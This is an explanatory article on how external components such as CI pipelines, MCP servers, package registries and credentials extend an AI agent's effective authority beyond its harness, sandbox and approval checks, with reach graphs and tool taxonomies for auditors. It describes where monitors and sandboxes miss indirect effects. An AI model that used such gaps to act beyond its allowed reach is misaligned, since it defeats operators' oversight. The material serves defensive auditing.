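# External components that extend an AI system's reach beyond its own controls, and how to identify them

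## What is an external component, and where does an AI system's own enforcement end?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model's output triggers an action, and the result returns to the model as text that it uses to write its next output. A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent needs other software to change a file or send a message. Much of that software existed before the agent and also serves other people and programs.

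An external component is anything outside the model, and outside the software that directly runs it, through which the agent can learn or change something. Organisations that deploy agents normally limit what an agent may do by giving it a fixed set of tools, requiring human approval for certain steps, or confining it to part of a machine. Some external components can carry an effect past these limits. This happens when the agent takes a step that its rules allow and another system reacts to that step, because the agent's rules don't apply to the reaction.

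### A coding agent with one repository

GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers a coding agent called Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent). A developer assigns it a task in a repository, the shared store of a project's source code and its history. The agent reads the code, writes changes, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes that other people can review. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, the agent can reach only the repository in which it opens the pull request. Normally GitHub creates a new branch (a separate line of work within the repository) for the agent, which can push changes only to that branch. If someone calls on the agent in an existing pull request, it can write to that pull request's branch.

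The model in this case reads the task and the code and writes out the next step. The harness is the software around the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) uses the word broadly, for the whole layer that surrounds a model with tools, sandboxes, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops. A narrower definition is more useful for tracing an agent's reach. Under that definition, the harness is the software that offers tools to the model, runs its tool calls and applies permission rules, and whatever the tools connect to is outside it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) treats the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice, so two teams may reasonably draw it in different places around the same product. An auditor mainly needs to know where a team drew it.

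A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a shell command. The model writes a structured request and the harness carries it out. Some tools come from an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is a common standard for connecting tools. For example, a company's bug tracker might supply an MCP server with a tool that lists open bugs. The server's code runs outside the harness, perhaps on another firm's machine. A skill is a package of instructions, and often code, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. In Zhou and colleagues' coding example, skill documents hold the project's conventions and workflow.

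To push its changes, the agent needs a credential, which is a token, key or password that lets its holder act under some identity. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can touch. In an older version of its documentation, GitHub describes a firewall that controls the sandbox's internet access. If the tests need a missing library, the agent installs it from a package registry, a service where people publish and install software packages, and this brings code by outside authors into the sandbox. When a repository changes, a CI/CD pipeline automatically builds, tests and deploys the software. GitHub calls its version Actions, and the individual automations workflows. A pipeline generally runs on other machines and holds credentials that the agent does not have.

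The code that the agent writes is easy to leave off this list. Fu and colleagues distinguish it from the model's abilities and the supplied harness, and their examples include regression tests, temporary tools and reusable skills. These artefacts don't appear on any tool list. If the agent writes a test and the pipeline later runs it, the test is in practice a way for the agent to act on the pipeline.

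### Four places of enforcement

An enforcement point is a place where software or a person checks an action against a rule and can refuse it. An agent's actions can be blocked in four places, which rely on quite different information.

**Trained refusals** come from the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. A refusal can draw on everything in the model's input, including the task, the stated purpose and the files it has read, which is more context than any later check has. But a refusal is a tendency in the model's output, with no separate mechanism enforcing it, and it comes before the action. The model's only information about what a running script does comes from what it has read and whatever is returned afterwards, and it may have none about the automation that a push triggers. Formal work on enforcement tends not to rely on the model behaving well. For instance,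 *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitored run satisfies its contract whatever the model proposes. The proof assumes only that the monitor intercepts the effects and interprets them correctly.

**Harness rules and approval prompts** apply to tool calls. The harness has the name and arguments of each call, and can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person to decide. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places a monitor at this boundary. Its policies can refer to model calls, messages between agents and earlier approvals, so a rule can depend on which exchange led to an action. An operating system does not have this history. But monitors at this layer "see only the actions an agent declares" (*Kairos*, 2026). An agent may declare "run the test suite", and the test suite can then do anything its process has permission to do. Approval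 prompts add human judgement but do not ensure that it is sound. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but *Agenra* assumes that the reviewer's decision is sound.

**The sandbox** restricts programs as they run, regardless of what the agent declared. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* presents it as an alternative to approving commands one at a time. The user defines which files and network domains commands can access, and the operating system enforces those limits on every command and its child processes. If a test suite starts ten other programs, the same limits apply to them. However, Anthropic notes that the built-in network proxy decides based on the requested hostname and does not inspect encrypted connections. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, warns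 that allowing a broad domain such as github.com allows any content on that domain, including content from other users. This is a problem for a coding agent, which may be unable to work without github.com.

**The access control of the resource** runs in the service that holds the repository. For each request, the service checks whether the identity behind the credential may perform the operation, regardless of which tool or script produced the request. GitHub limits its agent's credentials to simple pushes and does not let the agent mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the person who requested the pull request cannot approve it, and that each commit names the developer as co-author. These are strong controls over the repository, but they do not consider the task or the reason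 for a change. If an agent works under a developer's own credential, the service cannot tell the two apart. The check also covers only the operation itself, such as whether a push goes through.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer security had terms for this problem long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's need to let people with different clearances share one computer. The study assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run their own programs, so a barrier around the machine would not be enough. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of authorised references. The list amounts to a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object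 (a file, device or program) and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson required that such a mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson reasoned that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and fully testable.

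His example was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data on a device, however, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which then worked on the program's behalf, "in effect an extension of that user", with the memory check mostly suspended. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the supervisor was far too large to test completely, so it could not itself count as the monitor. Similarly, a confined coding agent can send a request to a CI/CD pipeline that has wider powers, and the pipeline can act on it without being bound by the agent's restrictions.

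Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) called the requirement of constant invocation "complete mediation", a name engineers still use: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It calls for a reliable way to identify the source of every request, and for scepticism about remembering the result of an earlier check to save time, because authority may have changed since.

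When a pipeline executes an agent's change, the resulting requests carry the pipeline's identity, which makes their real source hard to recover. A user who tells the harness to stop asking about a certain command creates the kind of remembered result that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Their paper dealt mainly with direct access to information, though they conceded that there seemed to be no conceptual reason to separate it from indirect access, and that only the mechanics differed. With agents, much of the difficulty is in indirect access.

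Current designs depend on the same condition. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate for agent frameworks whose guarantee holds only if every effect reaches the gate before it takes place. Developers can put the gate at the single point where the framework invokes tools and scan their code for calls that bypass it, but the scan misses calls inside third-party software. A stronger method uses the operating system's kernel or the network configuration to block every other route out of the tool processes. Even then, the gate covers only the channels on which it is installed, so it does not cover a build server elsewhere.

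Wider coverage also has a drawback. *Kairos* places its monitor on the host machine, where input and output pass in both directions, so coverage no longer depends on what the agent declares. But whether an effect is authorised often depends on where a piece of data came from and what the user intended, and *Kairos* acknowledges that a monitor at that level can only approximate the data's origin and cannot specify the intent in advance. A monitor that gives only yes-or-no decisions will therefore tend either to block legitimate work or to let attacks through. This is a good argument for keeping several enforcement points, but it also explains why having several does not guarantee complete mediation, since each can work as designed and all of them can still miss an effect.

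### When a component leaves a control gap

A control gap exists when two conditions hold together:

- The component lets the agent cause an effect that it could not cause alone.
- No check set for the agent decides on that effect.

A check decides on an effect if it has the information that identifies the effect and could refuse on that basis. The phrase "set for the agent" excludes checks that concern somebody else. For example, a deployment pipeline usually has its own access rules, but these establish that the pipeline may deploy, not whether this agent should be able to cause a deployment. The definition applies to a component and an effect together, so the same component can leave a gap for one effect and none for another.

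A calculator takes numbers and returns a number. It improves the agent's arithmetic and changes nothing outside the loop, so there is no gap, even though nobody checks the individual sums. This holds only if the tool just does arithmetic. A "calculator" that evaluates any expression in a programming language is an interpreter, and an auditor should assess it as one.

The model alone cannot reach the web. A search tool brings in outside text and sends the model's queries to the search company. A harness rule that permits searching covers the reading of public pages, so there is no gap in enforcement there. But if the agent puts a customer's name into a query, the name leaves the organisation, and neither a rule that merely allows the tool nor a proxy that filters by hostname covers that disclosure.

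An email tool meets the condition of a new effect because its messages reach other people. *Kairos* observes that an effect on an outside party can't be reversed once it is sent, whereas the host can hold back a change to stored data and discard it later. The check therefore has to come before sending. If the harness shows a person the recipient and the full text and waits for approval, there is no gap, however much harm a bad email could do. Blanket permission to send leaves the same kind of gap as the search tool, and probably a worse one, because the agent also chooses who receives the information.

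The repository is the most instructive case because the answer can change while the agent's tools, sandbox and credential stay the same. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project and does not run workflows on its changes until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gives the reason: workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. The same announcement introduces a setting that lets repository administrators remove the approval step, because waiting for approval slows feedback on the agent's work. Without that step, a permitted push starts automation that may hold powers the agent was never given, and both conditions hold unless some other check covers what that automation does.

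If a hurried reviewer approves a harmful workflow run, that is a failed check under this definition, not a control gap. The distinction matters because a failed check calls for a better-informed reviewer or a stricter rule, while a gap calls for adding a check where none exists. An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause, directly or through other components, and control gaps are the part of that authority that no check covers.

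### How existing harnesses register and isolate tools

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of how much of this harnesses in actual use handle. It covers 70 publicly available agent projects from a list frozen on 23 March 2026. Of these, 67 are open-source repositories, and Wei reconstructed the other three from public technical material. AI agents helped to navigate the code under a fixed protocol, and human researchers made the final coding judgements. The researchers re-examined a sample of 15 projects, with 94 per cent initial agreement across the coded fields.

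Wei sorted the projects by the way in which tools enter the harness:

| How tools enter the harness | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit registry, which the program fills through calls | 24 | 34.3% |
| Mainly through MCP | 10 | 14.3% |
| Fixed in the source code | 8 | 11.4% |
| Markers (decorators) on functions in the source code | 7 | 10.0% |
| Plugins that the harness loads while running | 7 | 10.0% |
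| Configuration files or a dedicated language | 6 | 8.6% |
| Managed catalogue with versioning and policy controls | 6 | 8.6% |
| Delegation to external services or proxy agents | 2 | 2.9% |

For someone tracing an agent's reach, the main distinction is whether a harness defines its tools in its own code or takes them from elsewhere. The MCP-first, plugin and delegation projects, 19 of the 70, take tools from elsewhere, so an auditor is unlikely to learn everything the tools can do by reading the harness's source code. The true number may well be higher, because the table gives each project only one pattern, and a harness with a registry can also accept MCP servers.

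The figures on isolation are more worrying. Wei found no isolation in 17 per cent of the projects, where tools run directly on the host machine. Another 45 per cent start tools in a separate process with only partial separation, 31 per cent use containers, and 7 per cent use WebAssembly, a format that allows fine-grained limits on what a program can do. In roughly six projects out of ten, the sandbox is absent or fairly weak, so protection depends on harness rules and on the access control of whatever the tools can reach. Forty per cent of the projects also keep no log of security events, and a further 35 per cent keep only basic text logs. An operator who misses a control gap in such a system may later find little evidence that the agent used it.

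The study describes what the software offers, and a careful operator can run a harness that has no isolation inside their own container. Wei acknowledges that closed commercial harnesses may differ, and the projects may have changed since March. Wei also found that projects with broader capabilities did not consistently have stronger approval and audit mechanisms, a result that seems likely to hold longer than the percentages. Some projects with considerable power to execute code had only modest oversight, while others with narrow capabilities had invested in safety early. The number of features in a harness is therefore a poor guide to how well it controls the components behind its tools.

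## Why can an agent do more than its list of tools says?

The obvious way to find out what an agent can do is to read its list of tools. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this view in *SemaClaw*, which describes their open-source framework for personal agents. They write that the boundary of what an agent can do is "precisely the union of its available tools".

An agent can do more than its tool list shows because a tool call can trigger further actions by other systems. When a coding agent pushes to a repository, the tool call ends as soon as the push succeeds, but the push starts automation that appears on no tool list. The agent still affects things outside its loop only through tool calls, so an investigator can in principle trace any effect back to one.

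Shortening the list doesn't necessarily reduce what an agent can do, either. Tool definitions take up space in the model's input, and Zhu and colleagues give the example of Playwright, a browser-automation package that adds 32 entries. They describe a shift towards coarser skills, each of which carries out a sequence of steps with a single command. The number of tools would fall sharply, but the agent could still cause the same effects.

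What an agent can do with a tool also depends on the credential behind it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through an MCP server with an older, broad type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two of those tools, both read-only, and no access to any other repository.

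### Permission and authority

A tool list does not capture an old distinction in computer security, which *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes as permission versus authority. Permissions determine what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects the program can cause, including those it causes through permitted interactions with other programs.

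Miller's example uses two programs and the file that lists a Unix system's user accounts. One program has permission to write to the file. The other does not, but it may send messages to the first. If the first program writes whatever text it receives, the second has authority to write to the file, and neither program has broken a rule.

An agent's direct permissions are the operations that someone has explicitly allowed it to perform on a resource. Its effective authority, or reach, is its authority in Miller's sense. Parkinson and colleagues define effective authority in nearly the same way, as the set of operation–resource pairs that an agent can cause the deployment to perform at a given time. The time matters because any pair that requires a token expiring at noon drops out of the set at noon.

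Authority depends on how programs behave as well as on who may access what. In Miller's example, if the first program checked each entry before writing it, the second program's authority would shrink without any change to the permissions. Similarly, a pipeline that builds whatever is in a repository passes on more authority than one that builds only reviewed changes, even if both have the same access settings.

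In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use two Unix commands that copy a file to show how much authority a simple tool can need. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two file names. The program must open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file its user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to the program, which needs access to nothing else. On ordinary systems, `cat` still runs with the user's full authority, but it doesn't need that authority for this job. An agent tool that accepts a repository name as text is like `cp`, because it needs a credential that covers every repository the model might legitimately name.

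Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, a program should have only the privileges its job requires. Miller finds it unclear whether this means least permission or least authority, and considers the difference enormous. Removing unused tools from an agent reduces its permissions, but its authority may hardly change if it can still start a powerful pipeline by pushing to a repository.

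### The confused deputy

The first program in Miller's example passes on its authority by design, but a program can also do so by mistake. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about which language features people used, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing information.

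Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given request. Checking file names would not have solved this, since users sometimes had good reason to send output to another directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for a program to select between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

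His account of when the fault arose applies most directly to agents. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler a new permission for another purpose. A job in a CI/CD pipeline can change in the same way. The job runs under its own identity but takes its instructions from whoever changed the repository. If an administrator adds a token to the job, the agent's authority grows while its tools, harness rules and credential stay the same. Someone who reviews only the agent will not find the change.

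Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It also related this property to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence results that others trust.

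However, a pipeline's designers may have intended it to run whatever the repository contains. It then resembles the willing program in Miller's example rather than a confused deputy, and making it distinguish between two sources of authority would fix nothing. The team has to decide whether it wants the agent to have the authority that the pipeline passes on.

### Reach as a graph

A directed graph makes indirect authority easier to trace. Draw a node for the agent and one for each component, and draw an edge from X to Y if control over X can be enough to change, run or use Y. The agent's reach is the set of nodes to which a path leads from the agent:

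*R*(*a*) = {*v* : a path of one or more edges leads from *a* to *v*}

You can compute an agent's full reach by listing everything it can change, run or use directly, then everything those components can change, run or use, and continuing until nothing new turns up. A computer can do this in time proportional to the number of components and links between them.

A coding agent might have three direct connections: it can push to a repository, start a test runner inside its sandbox, and install software from a package mirror that it cannot modify. A push starts a CI job that can read a token for publishing to a package registry. Two other teams' builds install packages from that registry. The CI job also writes to a build cache (a store of intermediate results that speeds up later builds). A separate release job uses this cache and holds a deploy key to the production service.

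| Component | How the agent's influence gets there | Components behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The agent pushes changes | 9 |
| Test runner | The agent starts it | 0 |
| Package mirror | The agent installs from it | 0 |
| CI job | A change in the repository starts it | 8 |
| Build cache | The CI job writes to it | 3 |
| Registry token | The CI job reads it | 3 |
| Release job | It builds from the cache | 2 |
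| Deploy key | The release job uses it | 1 |
| Production service | The key permits deployment to it | 0 |
| Package registry | The token permits publishing to it | 2 |
| Second team's build | It installs from the registry | 0 |
| Third team's build | It installs from the registry | 0 |

The agent reaches three components directly and twelve in all. The last column gives each component's blast radius, the set of other components that someone could affect by misusing it. The token's blast radius contains three components, although the token is only a short string of characters in the job's settings.

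If the team removes the token from the CI job, the agent can no longer reach the token, the registry or the two other builds, which leaves eight components. If the team also stops the CI job from writing to the cache that the release job uses, the agent loses access to four more, including production. The repository, the test runner, the mirror and the CI job remain. (A private cache for the CI job would count as a fifth component, but the agent couldn't reach anything else through it.) The agent keeps all its tools, and the pipeline still tests its work. Cutting the link between the repository and the CI job would leave only three components, but the team would lose the automatic tests.

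Each component in this example has only one incoming edge, so each cut removes everything behind it. In real systems, a component may have several. If the release job also installed packages from the registry, separating the cache alone would remove only the cache and leave eleven components, because the registry would provide a second route to production. A team should therefore recompute the reach after each proposed change.

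An edge is guarded if the step it represents must pass a check set for the agent. For example, if a person must approve each run of the CI job, the edge from the repository to the job is guarded. The agent can then reach only three components without that approval, but all twelve are still within its reach because one approval lets it reach the other nine.

A guarded edge does not guarantee that every step after it has been checked, either. A person who approves a test run may have considered whether the tests are safe to run but never thought about publishing packages. Likewise, someone who approves a release after reading the source code has not examined what the CI job left in the cache. An auditor has to determine whether an earlier check covered each later step, and mark a control gap where none did.

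### What an algorithm can decide

Finding an agent's reach in a fixed graph is easy. It is harder when the agent, or a program acting for it, can change who has access to what, because the graph then changes too. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a question of this kind in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their "safety problem" is whether a given subject can ever acquire a particular right to a given object.

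Harrison and colleagues' model starts from an access matrix, the table of subjects, objects and permitted operations that Anderson's reference monitor relied on. Each command checks whether certain rights are in the table and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. They proved that no algorithm can correctly answer the safety question, whether a right can leak, for every starting table and every set of commands. Someone can choose the commands so that the table behaves like the memory of a general-purpose computer and a right leaks exactly when the computation reaches a certain state. An algorithm that always detected leaks would therefore solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve.

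The proof depends on being able to choose the commands freely and create new subjects or objects without limit. A system that can create neither has only finitely many possible tables, so a long enough search will give an answer. Harrison and colleagues also showed that the problem is decidable in restricted cases. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a complexity proof for systems whose commands each perform a single operation and the other in a mapping between two versions of the problem. Neither error is in the general undecidability theorem. People often read too much into that theorem. Miller points out that it shows it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design an undecidable set of rules, but not that the question is undecidable for every protection system.

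The take-grant model shows what a fixed set of rules can achieve. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security is decidable in time linear in its size. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, developed such an algorithm for take-grant. The model is a graph whose edges carry rights, and it allows four kinds of change:

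- **Take:** a subject with the take right over a node can copy that node's rights to other nodes.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over a node can give it rights that the subject already has.
- **Create:** a subject can add a new node and hold rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights that it has over another node.

In the simplest version, every node is an active program, so one program can acquire a right that another holds whenever a chain of take and grant edges connects them. The direction of the edges doesn't matter because cooperating programs can create new nodes and pass rights through them. Checking whether a program can acquire a right therefore takes little more than a search for connected nodes, even though the programs can create any number of new nodes.

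The speed comes from the strong assumptions that rights move only through the four rules and that every program passes them on if it can. A production platform may make access depend on an approval, a time limit or the branch a change came from, and the four rules can't express such conditions. If a team models its platform with take-grant anyway, the accuracy of the answer depends on how closely the rules match the platform.

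Both results concern the acquisition of rights, so even a perfect answer would not settle what an agent can affect. In the twelve-component example, the agent never obtains the deploy key and cannot acquire the right to deploy, but it can still change what the release job deploys. For this reason, Miller classes every analysis based on permissions alone as unsafe. He prefers a bound on authority. The easiest one to compute uses only the layout of the graph and assumes that every program is hostile. It reliably shows that the agent cannot affect a component if no path leads there, but a path shows only that the agent might be able to.

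A team can add an edge to the current graph for each change in permissions that the agent could cause. For example, if the agent can edit the file that defines the CI job, the graph needs edges to every credential that an edited job could request. A search of the graph then covers those possibilities without simulating each sequence of changes.

The resulting reach is usually too large, because influence that is possible at each step may not carry through the whole path. For example, the CI job might write only to a part of the cache that the release job doesn't use. Coarse nodes cause the same problem. If the token can publish only one package, and neither of the other teams installs it, their two builds should be excluded, which reduces the count to ten. Ignoring timing adds more false paths, such as when a token expires before the job that could misuse it starts.

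A team can tighten the estimate with facts about how particular programs behave. Miller calls the result a behaviour-based bound. It lies between the easy estimate and the agent's actual authority, which is intractable to compute. If a small publishing program accepts only packages that a named person has signed, and the team has tested this, the edge from the token can end at that program. This effort is best spent on programs that could do widespread damage. Miller defined these bounds informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions for a small programming language.

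All of this assumes that the list of edges is complete. A missing edge makes the graph underestimate reach, and no later analysis of the graph will reveal it. Parkinson and colleagues face this problem with their proposed service, which issues temporary credentials to agents. The service can account for the authority it has issued, but credentials stored inside tools, tokens that tool servers retain and confused deputies can all add authority that it has no record of.

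In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove a different undecidability result about agents themselves: no program can decide for every agent whether it will ever attempt an action outside its permissions. Their example is an agent told to simulate a computation and attempt a forbidden deletion only if the computation stops, so predicting the deletion would solve the halting problem. They conclude that static access control cannot govern agents, but the proof does not support so broad a conclusion. It concerns predicting what an agent will attempt, and an enforcement point can refuse a forbidden deletion without predicting it. Assessing reach doesn't require such predictions either, because reach covers what the agent could cause, whatever it decides to do.

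### Combining permissions across agents

Organisations increasingly run several agents over the same resources, and permissions that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination. One agent might read customer records and write summaries to a shared folder, while another reads the folder and posts updates to a public page. Together they could publish information from customer records, which neither could do alone.

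Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a method for finding such combinations before anyone deploys the agents. It places an organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at the root, divisions and teams below it, and individual resources at the ends of the branches. Parisel uses "blast radius" for the distance between two actions in this tree, a narrower meaning than the usual one:

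`d(a, b) = F × 2^-(2D + 1)`

*D* is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both resources. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero. If only the whole organisation contains both resources, *D* is 0 and the second factor is 1/2. The factor is 1/8 one level down and 1/32 two levels down. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the resources. Sensitivity never outweighs organisational distance, because *F* can at most double the result while each level changes it fourfold.

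Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as influence in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply. For a meeting through a resource, the method calculates the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For direct communication, it considers all the actions of both agents. If the result is at least θ, a threshold the organisation chooses, the method draws an arc between the agents. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along these arcs.

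A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions further apart than a set budget, the organisation must have explicitly permitted every arc, and there must be no "collusion", which here means a pattern of permissions and implies no intent. Collusion exists when an agent influences another and can also approve that other agent's access, when one agent influences another that decides the first one's access, or when the combined reach of connected agents spans two areas that policy keeps apart.

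Parisel's worked example shows why reviewing agents one by one can fail. An agent in finance submits evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads the queue and writes a decision that can release a resource to the first. Measured by distance, each agent's effective autonomy is about 0.22, well within a budget of 0.5. The method still flags the pair because the requesting agent supplies the evidence used to decide its own request. A coding agent and a reviewing agent could easily have the same relationship if the reviewer relies on the coding agent's description of its changes.

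The threshold is the weakest part of the theory. The method discards arcs below θ before it looks for paths, and the calculation for resource meetings leaves out what the second agent can write. Suppose one agent can only write to a queue in finance, and another reads only that queue and writes the deployment policy in engineering. The only write–read pair is at the queue, where the distance is zero, so with the example's θ of about 0.22 there is no arc. The second agent's own actions are also about 0.22 apart, which is within the budget. The pair therefore meets all three conditions, although the first agent's text may determine what goes into the deployment policy. Setting θ to zero restores the arc, and the organisation then has to permit it explicitly. Using distance to rank paths after the search would do less harm than using it to discard them beforehand.

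Parisel's graph is also limited because only agents can be nodes. The twelve-component example contains a single agent, so its graph would have one node and no arcs, and the agent's effective autonomy would cover only the three components it reaches directly. A team can work around this by entering the CI job, the release job and the two other builds as if they were agents. With θ set to zero, the method then finds all twelve components, eight as resources and four as agents.

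In other respects the method overestimates, as Parisel acknowledges. It assumes an agent can take every action of every agent it can reach, and it counts paths whose successive steps may rely on unrelated resources. It also measures organisational distance, not severity, so it puts reading a database and deleting it at distance zero from each other. Parisel illustrates the theory with a constructed example and leaves the choice of thresholds and the accuracy of the warnings to future work. Nobody yet knows how many of the combinations the method flags in a real organisation would be dangerous.

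## How can external components be classified?

A reach graph treats every component as the same kind of node. To decide which components need attention first, a team also has to know what the agent can do through each one. Most existing classifications cover only tools, the components that an agent calls directly. They describe the agent's direct permissions fairly well, but they are of little use for assessing its effective authority unless an auditor adds to them.

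### NIST's taxonomies of tools

In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) held a workshop on agent tools with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, reports the results. NIST wanted a shared vocabulary so that developers could tell customers what an agent's tools can do and outside researchers could report flaws by type of tool. The participants proposed seven ways to structure a taxonomy but did not settle on one.

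| Approach | What it asks about a tool | Useful for | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Which actions does it enable? | Describing an agent's abilities to others | Mainly the tool itself |
| Access patterns | Can it reach external resources, and can it write? | Setting permissions | The credential and the configuration |
| Risk | How severe is the possible harm, does it linger, and is it reversible? | Deciding what to review first | What the tool connects to |
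| Reliability | Does it work, and can a given model use it consistently? | Choosing tools for a task | The model, which may change |
| Modality | Does it take text, images, robot commands or something else? | Planning tests and filters | Mainly the tool itself |
| Monitoring | Do existing logs show its effects? | Preparing for investigations | The logs that the operator keeps |
| Autonomy | How freely can the agent use it without the user? | Placing approval steps | The harness settings |

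NIST notes that a risk-based taxonomy depends on deployment conditions, and that access patterns and autonomy may depend on how someone implements the tool. For example, a tool that runs database commands has the same function everywhere, but its risk depends on its credentials. It is fairly harmless with a read-only credential for a copy of the data, but is one of the most dangerous tools an agent can have with a write credential for the live customer database. A vendor can therefore state a tool's function in the product documentation, but most of the information about its access, autonomy and risk can come only from the organisation that deploys it. This seems a good reason to combine several approaches, as some participants suggested.

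NIST worked out two of the seven in more detail. The functional taxonomy divides tools by purpose:

- **Perception** tools let the model observe its environment. Examples are internal databases, monitoring systems and internet search.
- **Reasoning** tools support planning, analysis and the management of the agent's own resources. Examples are calculators, simulations and memory.
- **Action** tools affect the environment directly. NIST lists seven types: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical extensions such as a robotic arm, interaction with people, and interaction with other agents.

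This classification works well as a checklist of abilities, and a developer can extend it. But it groups tools by their main purpose, so it can leave out their other effects. Internet search and an internal database are both classified as sensors, although only the search sends its queries to another company. Memory is classified as reasoning, although a note an agent saves today may change what another run of the agent does next week.

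The other taxonomy is a grid of access patterns, with an example system in each cell:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Answering from a fixed document collection | Using one application's interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| **Untrusted environment** | Deep research on the web | Browser use | Computer use |

The columns show how much the agent can change, and the rows show whether it works among resources that strangers control, which matters because a web page may contain text written to mislead the model. A team can place an agent in the grid within minutes. An agent in the bottom right cell deserves more scrutiny than one in the top left.

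Classifying a component correctly still requires knowledge of the deployment. Whether a repository is trusted depends on who can contribute to it. A coding agent that installs packages from a public registry brings outside code into its trusted environment. The rows also combine two separate risks, that hostile content can come in and that private information can go out.

### Public tools in numbers

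*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) applied the functional taxonomy to 177,436 public MCP tools. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected servers from GitHub and Smithery (a registry of MCP servers) and used two well-known lists to make sure prominent servers were included. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, read their README files (a repository's introductory documentation), rejected entries that were not servers, and extracted the tools. This and other filtering left 19,388 servers, with data up to February 2026.

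The same model then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. To test the result, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They matched the model 81 per cent of the time on these three categories. Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Stein also measured generality, meaning whether a server gives access to an unconstrained environment, such as any website, or a constrained one, such as a single company's API. For this measure, the match was 72 per cent and kappa was only 0.3, so the generality figures need more caution.

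Stein measured stakes indirectly, by linking each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and from there to an occupation. In an O\*NET survey, workers rate how much their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Occupations that score from 50 to 75 out of 100 count as medium-stakes, and those above 75 as high-stakes. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the main exception, and Stein used payment tools to show how regulators could monitor such a trend. Because the score describes the occupation rather than the tool, a tool that lists log files and one that wipes a server could both fall under systems administration and receive the same score.

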